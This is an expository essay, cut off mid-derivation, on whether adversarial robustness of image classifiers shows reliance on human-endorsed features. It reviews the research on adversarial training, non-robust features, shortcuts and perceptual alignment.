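# Is adversarial robustness enough to show that a model relies on reasons people would endorse?

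## Robustness, features and endorsed reasons

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep its answer when someone alters its input slightly, even if that person picks the most damaging alteration. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture, stored as a list of pixel values, and give a score to each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Developers collect pictures that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, until it makes few errors on them. The rule that connects pixels to labels therefore comes from training and is not written by the developers. The research often uses three collections of labelled pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet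 (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

Training of this kind rewards correct labels regardless of how the classifier arrives at them. A feature is any property of the input, visible to people or not, that a model can use to reach its answer, and some useful features are not ones the developer had in mind. A common example is a classifier for cows and camels. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels on sand, so the colour of the ground predicts the label well. Bell and Wang (2024) describe in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* how such a classifier tends to label a cow as a camel when the background is yellow.

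### Small changes and how to measure them

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a carefully chosen change, too small to notice, could shift a network's prediction to almost anything. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an arithmetic explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If every value is raised by a small amount ε where its weight is positive and lowered by ε where its weight is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5, even though no single value changes noticeably. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks,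 though more complicated, behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work. With ε at 0.007, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time.

Many readers concluded from this that if an invisible change flips a model's answer, the model must have been using something people can't see. The forum post *reasons not to trust ai*, for instance, treats adversarial inputs as a main piece of evidence that AI systems have "alien concepts". The proposal that robustness shows good reasons reverses the inference and holds that once invisible changes no longer flip the answer, the model must be using what people use.

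Two norms are standard for measuring how slight a change to a picture is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which the change moves any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts, which is ordinary straight-line distance. In a picture with four pixel values, each between 0 and 1, adding 0.03 to all four is a change of size 0.03 in ℓ∞ and √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06 in ℓ2. Adding 0.06 to only one value is a change of size 0.06 in both. The two changes are therefore the same size in ℓ2, but the second is twice as large in ℓ∞.

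A perturbation set, usually written Δ, is the set of changes under which the model's answer must stay the same. Most work uses all changes up to some maximum size, called the budget (ε), in a norm such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's public leaderboard, set budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. (Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so 8/255 is a change of eight levels.) Neither of the CIFAR-10 perturbation sets contains the other. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Replacing a picture's background, such as a meadow with a beach, normally exceeds both budgets.

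These budgets are small because the true label should stay the same throughout the set. No choice of set is neutral beyond that requirement, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call the "right" Δ a question for each domain. Calling a model robust without naming the perturbation set is therefore incomplete.

### Testing and training

Researchers report robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a model answers correctly under every attack they try within the perturbation set. Ideally it would cover every change in the set, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. A certificate proves that a model's answer at one input cannot change within a stated radius, so certificates can provide a lower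 bound.

Even the best models are only partly robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 robust models. Among them, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 75.28% under attack. An attack within this budget therefore turns a correct answer into a wrong one on nearly a fifth of the test set, so robustness cannot be evidence about the model's reasons on those pictures.

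The usual way to get such a model is adversarial training, which means training on the worst changes within the perturbation set that a search can find at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the picture. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner part is an attack, which holds the classifier fixed and finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The outer part is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change.

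In practice, the attack starts near the original picture and repeats two steps. It shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the result back inside Δ if it falls outside. Training then uses the altered picture with its original label. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the worst-case loss is small, no allowed attack can fool the model. That guarantee covers only changes within Δ, and the attack doesn't prove that the bad change it finds is the worst one.

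### What counts as an endorsed reason

An endorsed reason is a feature that an informed person would accept, for the task at hand, as a reason for the answer. A shortcut, often called a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but is not an endorsed reason. A feature is legible if a person can recognise it, whether or not it is an endorsed reason. Grass, for example, is legible but is a poor reason to answer "cow". Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token which technicians place on the patient before taking an X-ray. Different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so it helped to predict how common the disease was. The token is legible, but no doctor would accept it as a sign of pneumonia. It would be an endorsed reason if the task were to identify which hospital took the X-ray.

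That definition is hard to apply when researchers have to sort hundreds of features. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) first asked crowd workers to treat a feature of an ImageNet class as spurious if it could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. Singla and Feizi therefore redefined a core feature as one that is always part of the object's definition, and a spurious feature as one that is likely to co-occur with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in pictures of a "band aid". They also sketch a formal version, in which the spurious feature adds no information about the label once the core features are known, but concede that it is incomplete because it leaves out other confounding factors.

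*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines spurious and harmful features by the classifier's behaviour. A bird feeder is a correlated feature for the class "hummingbird" because it often appears with hummingbirds but sometimes without them. It becomes spurious when a classifier learns it as a feature of the class, and harmful when a picture of a feeder without a hummingbird is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird". A feature shared by two classes can also be harmful. If water jets are more common in training pictures of fireboats than of fountains, the classifier may call a fountain a fireboat.

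The two definitions classify the same features differently. Singla and Feizi count the feeder as spurious even if no model has ever used it, because feeders are not parts of hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues count it as only correlated until a classifier relies on it, and a classifier that treats it as mild supporting evidence may do no harm. The definitions also disagree about the dog's limbs. Singla and Feizi's final wording makes them core, but because cats have limbs too, a literal reading of the set-based definition makes them a correlated feature for "dog". Neuhaus and colleagues presumably did not intend this result, and they acknowledge that a proper definition is difficult.

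Neither definition captures endorsement, because people use surroundings too, often rightly. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name a marked object. When the object was very small and people could see only the box immediately around it, they got 14% right. Their accuracy was 4.7 times as high when they could see the whole photograph. For the largest objects, it was only 1.1 times as high. A grey smudge beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, and a person who says so has a good reason, even though the keyboard isn't part of the mouse. But if the task is to spot cows that have strayed onto a beach, relying on the background defeats the purpose.

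Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation objectionable, as well as about particular cases. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and identified the objection in each. The objection was failure on new data in 126 papers, irrelevance to the task in 104, harm in 80 and a difference from how people do the task in 53, with some papers counted more than once. Only 12 used "spurious" in the statistician's sense, to mean a relationship that is not causal. Robustness tests usually use perturbations that people fail to notice, so they bear most directly on difference from people, the least common of those four objections. Likeness to people is also not the same as endorsement, since a doctor might come to accept, on good evidence, a faint pattern in a scan that no doctor had previously looked for.

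### Three versions of the sufficiency claim

Robustness is sufficient for endorsed reasons if every robust model relies on them, so one robust model that relies on a shortcut would refute sufficiency. It is necessary if every model that relies on endorsed reasons is robust, which a fragile model that relies on them would refute. An auditor who accepts only necessity can reject a model for failing a robustness test, but can't approve one for passing it. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness in a broader sense, but they make no claim about reasons.

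Stability alone does not show that a model relies on reasons people would endorse. A classifier that answers "panda" to every picture never changes its answer, but it ignores what is in the picture. The claim that robustness shows good reasons is therefore worth considering only for models with high robust accuracy, whose answers are correct as well as stable. People who make this claim may mean any of three things, and evidence against one does not necessarily count against another.

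The training claim is that adversarial training produces models that rely on endorsed reasons. Tsipras and colleagues argue for a modest form of it. They reason that the perturbation set contains changes that people ignore, and a model with low loss across the set must ignore them too, so robust models should be more aligned with human vision than standard ones. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes the same mechanism as a prior, meaning a built-in preference among the features a model could learn. Choosing changes that do not affect people encourages the model to use features similar to theirs. Both arguments are comparative, so a robust model that still uses some shortcuts does not refute them. However, the step from ignoring the same changes to using the same features needs defending. Changing an image's pixels by eight steps of brightness will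 not turn a meadow into a beach, so a classifier can learn to ignore such changes and still rely on the grass.

An auditor handed a finished model needs a different claim, the evidence claim, that passing a robustness test is evidence of endorsed reasons however the developer trained the model. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often models that rely on endorsed reasons pass than models that rely on shortcuts. Suppose half of all models rely on endorsed reasons and half on shortcuts, and that 80% of the first group pass but only 40% of the second. A pass then raises the chance that a model relies on endorsed reasons from 50% to 67%. If both groups passed equally often, a pass would not change that chance. A pass could well be good evidence that a model doesn't rely on invisible pixel patterns but almost no evidence that it doesn't rely on backgrounds, and it could become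 weaker evidence once developers train for the test. The broad measurements so far are not encouraging. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak average correlation between robustness and alignment with human vision, though some alignment benchmarks did track robustness closely. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the two need separate tests.

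The guarantee claim is that a certificate ensures that a model relies on reasons people would endorse. It is the strongest of the three claims and the easiest to refute, since a single counterexample is enough. The claim is appealing because a certificate is a proof, but it proves only that the model's answer stays the same within a given radius of an input, not which features the model uses. A classifier could tell cows from camels by the colour of the ground in every certified photograph, and all the certificates would still be valid.

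## The view that robust features are the ones people use

Tsipras and colleagues argued that a model trained to ignore the changes people ignore should come closer to human vision. Most of the case for treating robustness as a sign of good reasons grew out of this invariance argument. It rests on an uncertain prediction about what a model will use once small changes can no longer alter its output, and Tsipras and colleagues called their own experiments on the point "only exploratory". For the prediction to hold, the features that models use and people don't must be mostly brittle, and a network that can no longer use them must fall back on the features people do use.

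### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the definitions on which the rest of the debate relies. They take a task with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and treat a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, which makes features comparable. A feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

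E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful, or robust for short, if it still correlates with the label after the worst change in the perturbation set:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Suppose that "has pointed ears" scores 0.5 on the first formula and a faint pixel pattern scores 0.8, and that the worst allowed change lowers these scores by 0.1 and 1.2 respectively. The ears feature is robust because it still scores 0.4, while the pattern drops to −0.4 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't use the second formula, so it favours the pattern. Adversarial training penalises the pattern because an attack can make it point to the wrong class.

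People figure in the two formulas only indirectly, through Δ, the set of allowed changes to an input. Researchers choose Δ so that people won't notice the changes. The definitions therefore don't establish whether a robust feature is one that people use, and Ilyas and colleagues ran experiments to find out what each kind of feature can do.

### Two altered training sets

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took a training picture, say of a frog, and a second picture drawn at random regardless of class, say of a truck. They adjusted the truck picture's pixels step by step until its representation in an adversarially trained network, the list of numbers computed just before the final scores, nearly matched the frog picture's. They labelled the result "frog" and did the same for every picture in the training set. Because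 the starting pictures were random, whatever remained of them could not help predict the labels. Only the features that the robust network used should still have been informative.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the ordinary way, without attacks. It was accurate on the original test pictures and fairly resistant to attacks. When they built a set in the same way from a standard network, the pictures mostly still looked like the random starting pictures. A network trained on that set was accurate but barely robust. They concluded that vulnerability comes at least partly from the data, not only from the training method.

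The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of a dog, for example, chose a target class such as "cat", and changed the pixels slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog. In one version they chose the targets at random. In the other they gave each class one fixed wrong label, so that every dog became a "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes in this second version would call dogs cats and fail on correctly labelled pictures.

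Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on the original, correctly labelled test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad animal classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
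| Mislabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Mislabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule figures are lower but provide stronger evidence. With random targets, the small changes might add faint but visible cat features to a dog image, and Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's calculation that such features yield a small amount of accuracy. Under the fixed rule, the visible features point strongly to the wrong class, so the 43.7% must come from features that people don't see.

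This is good evidence that standard networks use real regularities that people can't see, but weaker evidence about what robust networks use. The robustified set preserves everything the robust network relied on, so if that network relied on grass to recognise cows, the set would preserve grass as a feature.

### What robust training does in a simple case

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which the effect of robust training can be calculated exactly. The two classes are Gaussian (bell-curve) clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The classifier that best fits such data classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. In effect, it weights each direction by the gap between the class centres divided by the variance. A direction in which points hardly vary gets a large weight, so a small push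 along it can flip the answer.

Two ways of measuring distance are at work here. The data's own metric, called the Mahalanobis distance, measures a step relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. The adversary's metric is plain ℓ2 length. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the classifier's vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two, and that for a fixed total variance it is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions. They also prove that robust training finds the same class centres but replaces Σ with

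Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and λ is a number that falls as the budget grows. With a budget of zero, λ is infinite and the formula gives back Σ. (The result holds for small budgets and for a slightly relaxed version of the problem.)

If two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01 and the class centres are equally far apart in both, the standard classifier gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. With λ at 10, the formula changes the variances to about 1.19 and 0.14, so the second direction gets less than nine times the weight of the first. The resulting classifier still uses the second, brittle direction, but much less than the data alone would justify.

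The theorem shows that robust training mixes the data's metric with the adversary's, whatever the adversary's metric is. Training against an ℓ2 adversary therefore moves the model towards ℓ2 distance, which supports the invariance argument only if ℓ2 distance tracks what people notice. Such training would not reduce the model's weight on a shortcut that separates the classes by a large ℓ2 distance.

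### Readable gradients and representations

The same mathematics helps explain an observation about real networks. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels measures how fast the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Plotted as a picture, it shows where a classifier is most sensitive. Tsipras and colleagues found that these plots look like noise for standard networks, whereas for adversarially trained ones they follow edges and other parts of the picture that matter to people. They only scaled and clipped the values before plotting them. In the two-direction example, the standard classifier's gradient is about 44 degrees from the line joining the class centres, and robust training reduces the angle to about 38 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the worst-case angle.

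Tsipras and colleagues then followed the gradient much further than in training, attacking networks on Restricted ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 40 after training with a budget of 1. Attacks on robust networks often produced pictures that look like members of another class, while attacks on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original. The evidence consists of sample pictures, which readers have to judge by eye. The pictures are also better evidence that the gradients are legible than that people would endorse the features behind them, since a gradient that neatly traced a bird feeder would be as readable as one that traced the hummingbird.

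In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues changed the pixels of one picture until its representation matched that of a second, unrelated picture. With a standard network, the result usually still looked like the first picture, so two pictures that look unrelated to a person can have almost the same representation. With a robust network, the result resembled the second picture, even when the starting picture was random or the target came from a class absent from the training data. When they limited how far the pixels could move, they got a close match on the robust network only once the limit was far larger than the changes used in training. Training for robustness to tiny changes had therefore also altered how the network responded to much larger ones.

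They also chose single numbers in the representation and searched for pictures that made each as large as possible. For robust networks, the search produced recognisable patterns, and maximising the same number gave the same pattern from different starting points. They could add "stripes" or "red limbs" to a photograph this way. For standard networks, the results were mostly meaningless to people.

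Engstrom and colleagues conclude only that robust representations are "more aligned" with human perception than those of standard networks, and that robust training is a promising way to impose a preference on what a network learns. Their experiments support the comparison, but do not show that every feature of a robust network is recognisable, let alone that a person would accept each one as a reason for the answer.

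### Steering what people and monkeys see

If robust networks and people share features, altering a picture to change a robust network's answer should also change a person's answer. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Online volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. The changes to each picture had an ℓ2 norm of at most 30. Spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, a change of that size would shift each value by about 20 of the 256 brightness levels. Random changes of this size do not affect people's answers.

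Changes designed on a standard network hardly affected people either. Changes designed on a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 affected them much more. At the full budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real picture of the target category, within the same budget, had no effect. The changes also worked on starting pictures from the internet and social media, with a success rate of 55%.

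This is the best behavioural evidence for the view, because it tests what robust networks respond to and not only what they ignore. It also qualifies the premise of the invariance argument, since people are insensitive to random changes of this size but not to all changes of this size. Gaziv and colleagues claim that robust training has largely, but not completely, closed the gap between models and people. Changes typically had to be about twice as strong to affect people as to affect the robust networks. The network trained at a budget of 3 was more like people than one trained at 1, but raising the budget to 10 brought no clear further gain in likeness and made the changes less effective on people.

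Similar methods can shift the activity of neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues recorded from macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. On the first day they measured the responses of several recording sites, usually ten, to natural pictures, and overnight they fitted a network's internal values to those responses. They then used the fitted network to design subtle changes to new pictures, meant to raise the activity of chosen sites without affecting the others. On the second day the changes shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, about two and a half times the unintended shift. In one example, a site whose normal responses ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second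 averaged 514. The network generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed, which the researchers attribute to a remaining mismatch between model and brain.

Reznik and colleagues list this experiment among those that used adversarially trained networks, but it does not compare them with standard ones. For that comparison they cite a 2026 study by Prince, Wang and colleagues, which found that robust networks gave stronger control of neurons. The conference abstract *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports that a standard network and a robust version of it predicted IT responses to natural pictures almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to make series of pictures meant to raise a site's activity in steps, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. Pictures from the robust network changed the neurons'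 activity precisely and in order, and the two networks differed greatly in how well they controlled it. Prince (2025) had proposed control as a stricter test than prediction, because the usual fitting methods are flexible enough to give good predictions even from a network with the wrong features.

According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, some networks that cannot generate pictures that drive neurons can still predict which pictures from other networks will do so. Such a network seems to contain features that matter to the brain along with others that don't, and a search for effective pictures exploits the others. If so, robust training may do more to suppress sensitivity to these extra features than to add human-like ones. That would fit the invariance argument, but only for extra sensitivities that small pixel changes can expose.

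Reznik and colleagues point out that successful steering requires only a partial overlap between two systems. Other comparisons with the brain are less favourable to the view that robust features are the ones people use. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex. The robust networks had similar representations despite their different designs, but those representations diverged from the monkeys'. Adversarial training may therefore lead networks to represent images in a common way that differs from how primates do.

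*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that networks became more robust when they were trained to match human brain activity as well as to classify pictures. The improvement was larger when the activity came from later stages of visual processing. Matching the networks to noise, or to brain responses to the wrong pictures, helped less. This suggests that brain-like features tend to be robust, but the claim that robustness is sufficient depends on the converse, that robust features are brain-like.

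### The number of dimensions in a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make the most ambitious argument for a connection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where they claim that fully solving adversarial examples requires bringing machine perception closer to human perception. If they are right, full robustness would guarantee at least some similarity to human perception, which is a version of the sufficiency claim.

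They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible inputs to which the network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's confidence passes that mark. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, mainly with the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

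Here each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction (unrelated to the λ in the Gaussian case). If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, d is 10. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, d is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

For CIFAR-10 the participation ratio can be at most 3,072, one dimension for each pixel value. Natural pictures of one class have a ratio of about 10, and a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples gives about 20. For a standard network the ratio is about 3,060. The pictures that the network classifies as "cat" vary in nearly every possible direction, and most of the samples look like noise to a person. ImageNet shows the same pattern, with a standard network's classes filling more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

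Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all dimensions passes close to every point. A picture of a dog therefore always has some input classified as "cat" nearby. In a simplified model with ellipsoids in place of real classes, the average squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. The squared distance between two random points is about 512.

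Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have lower-dimensional classes, as the theory predicts, although none had been trained for low dimension. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, and at least 150 dimensions by the second method, which tends to underestimate. Recognisable samples appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, those classes were horses, dogs and deer.

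The evidence supports a correlation and, in the simplified model, a causal mechanism. The paper calls lower dimension a "likely prerequisite" for robustness, which is a weaker claim than its title makes. Its human baseline is also questionable because it measures natural photographs of a class. People will confidently call many other things a cat, including drawings and photographs in strange colours, so the set of images they recognise as cats presumably has more than 10 or 20 dimensions.

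The bigger problem for the claim that robustness is enough is that two sets of pictures can have the same number of dimensions but different content. A network's "cow" class could consist of pictures of meadows, with or without cows. That set could have as few dimensions as the set of cow pictures and lie just as far from every beach scene. So even if full robustness required the network's classes to have as few dimensions as people's, it would not show that the network was detecting cows.

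### Are robust features a separate kind?

The view assumes that researchers can sort features into robust and non-robust ones, and that people use the robust ones. Two lines of criticism of these assumptions support different conclusions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute the claim that non-robust features are as genuine as any others. They argue that a truly useful feature, like those people use, should help with many kinds of learning, not only with predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust training sets in the manner of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels but had the network match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy of the resulting features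 by the accuracy reached with the original pictures, and they took the lowest of the four ratios. This was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set on CIFAR-10, and 0.672 and 0.134 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

These results contradict the strong reading of Ilyas and colleagues' title, but they support the view that robust features are the ones people use. Non-robust features seem to be tricks that work for one kind of training, while robust features carry over to other kinds, as one would expect of real content. Still, a feature can be useful for many tasks without being a good reason for a particular decision. Grass, for example, would help a network fill in a hidden patch of meadow, but it would be a poor reason to label an animal a cow.

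Li and colleagues' other finding is less welcome to the view. Networks trained on robustified sets had little robustness under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.37% in one test with ordinary training, and only 0.23% for a network trained to match altered copies. Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap with a different attack on CIFAR-10:

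| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack at 3/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, on the robustified set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

The robustified set makes a large difference at 3/255, as Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts, but the benefit almost disappears at 8/255. Li and colleagues infer that robust features alone are not enough for a robust network. Crawford and colleagues instead conclude that the set was never free of non-robust features. They used the network trained on the robustified set to build another set by the same procedure. If the network had learned only robust features, the new pictures should have resembled their target class, but they looked much more like the pictures from a standard network.

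Their explanation is that a training set does not determine which features a network will learn, because features depend on how the network processes the picture. They also cite earlier work suggesting that robust features may be combinations of many useful non-robust ones. A network with ordinary training can then pick out the non-robust components and ignore the robust combination. If so, "robust" describes how a particular network combines what it detects, and researchers can't isolate the human-like features of a picture just by checking which ones survive an attack.

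Crawford and colleagues also identify adversarial examples that exploit a quirk of one network rather than features of the data. These examples leave other networks with the same design and training almost unaffected. At a tiny perturbation budget of 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks on a standard network were of this kind by the paper's loosest threshold, but at 8/255 almost none were. Adversarial training protects against these attacks as well as attacks that manipulate brittle features. Part of a gain in robust accuracy can therefore come from removing quirks, which doesn't show that the network has moved to better reasons.

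Salvatore and colleagues object to the feature account for different reasons. They see accepting non-robust features as a retreat from trying to align machine vision with human vision. They also argue that robust networks do more than drop particular features, because the whole set of inputs they assign to a class shrinks.

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that robustness would be enough. They call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people choose the notion of similarity that makes some features count as brittle. They conclude that models which are both robust and interpretable will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". Training a model to resist small pixel changes encodes one such prior, that tiny changes don't matter, but it doesn't specify which of the large, visible features are good reasons for the answer.

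## The view that a robust feature can be a shortcut

In the extreme case, a classifier that answers "panda" to every picture is perfectly robust but doesn't rely on any reasons. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define robustness as the average size of the smallest change that switches a classifier's answer, and point out that this number does not depend on the true labels.

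Robust accuracy depends on the labels, but on some tasks a constant classifier still scores highest. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which the inputs are points on a line, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that learns the stripes makes no errors on unaltered points, but a change of size ε can push any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack.

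Requiring correct answers doesn't rule out shortcuts, because labels record which answer is right for each picture but not why. If a cow and a meadow match the labels equally often, and both take a large change to remove, a classifier can reach the same robust accuracy by relying on either. Robustness, the size of the change needed to alter a feature, doesn't show whether the feature bears on the answer, which is what endorsement concerns.

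### Size is not relevance

Fawzi and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, arguing that, among classifiers with similar error rates, the more robust one has learned a "stronger concept", closer to the essence of the task. Their example uses small pictures that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the vertical-line pictures slightly brighter all over. A classifier can get every picture right by adding up the pixel values or by detecting the direction of the line. In a two-by-two-pixel picture, with each pixel only 0.05 brighter or darker than neutral, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 is enough to change the brightness classifier's answer, and a person would hardly see it. An attacker has to visibly alter the line to change the answer of a classifier that detects direction.

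The example works because Fawzi and colleagues treat line direction as the point of the task. If the pictures instead came from a camera test, and the task was to judge whether the exposure was high or low, brightness would be the endorsed reason and line direction would be the shortcut. The pictures, labels and classifiers would be the same, so the classifier that uses line direction would still be more robust. Because the robustness figures stay the same when the endorsed reason changes, they can't be used to identify which reason is endorsed.

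Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. Shape, location or the number of white pixels could each separate stars from moons in the training data, and nothing in that data showed that people meant the network to use shape.

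Location can also be a more robust feature than shape. Suppose each shape covers 100 white pixels on a black background, and a star and a moon in the same corner differ in 40 pixels. Turning the star into a moon is then an ℓ2 change of √40, or about 6.3. Moving the star to an empty corner changes 200 pixels, which is an ℓ2 change of √200, or about 14.1.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend adversarial attacks as a diagnostic. If an attack changes a model's answer without changing what the picture shows, they take this as a sign of something like a shortcut. But a model that resists these attacks may still rely on a shortcut such as a star's position, because an attacker limited to small changes can't move the star across the picture.

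### One strong feature and 1,600 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why robust training often lowers ordinary accuracy. It also shows how a feature's size affects whether a robustly trained classifier uses it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Many weak features are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With 1,600 weak features and η = 0.1, the sign of any single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time.

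Together they do far better. Their average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√1600 = 0.025, so it has the wrong sign only if chance moves it by more than four standard deviations:

Pr[correct] = Φ(0.1 / 0.025) = Φ(4) ≈ 99.997%

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate, so ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that uses the average instead.

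If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, they can shift each weak feature by 0.2 against the label. This moves the average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(−4), or about 0.003%. The classifier that relies on the strong feature stays at 95%, because that feature is either +1 or −1 and no budget below 1 can reverse its sign.

No cleverer combination of the features escapes this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's standard error rate is δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

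(0.95 / 0.05) × δ = 19δ

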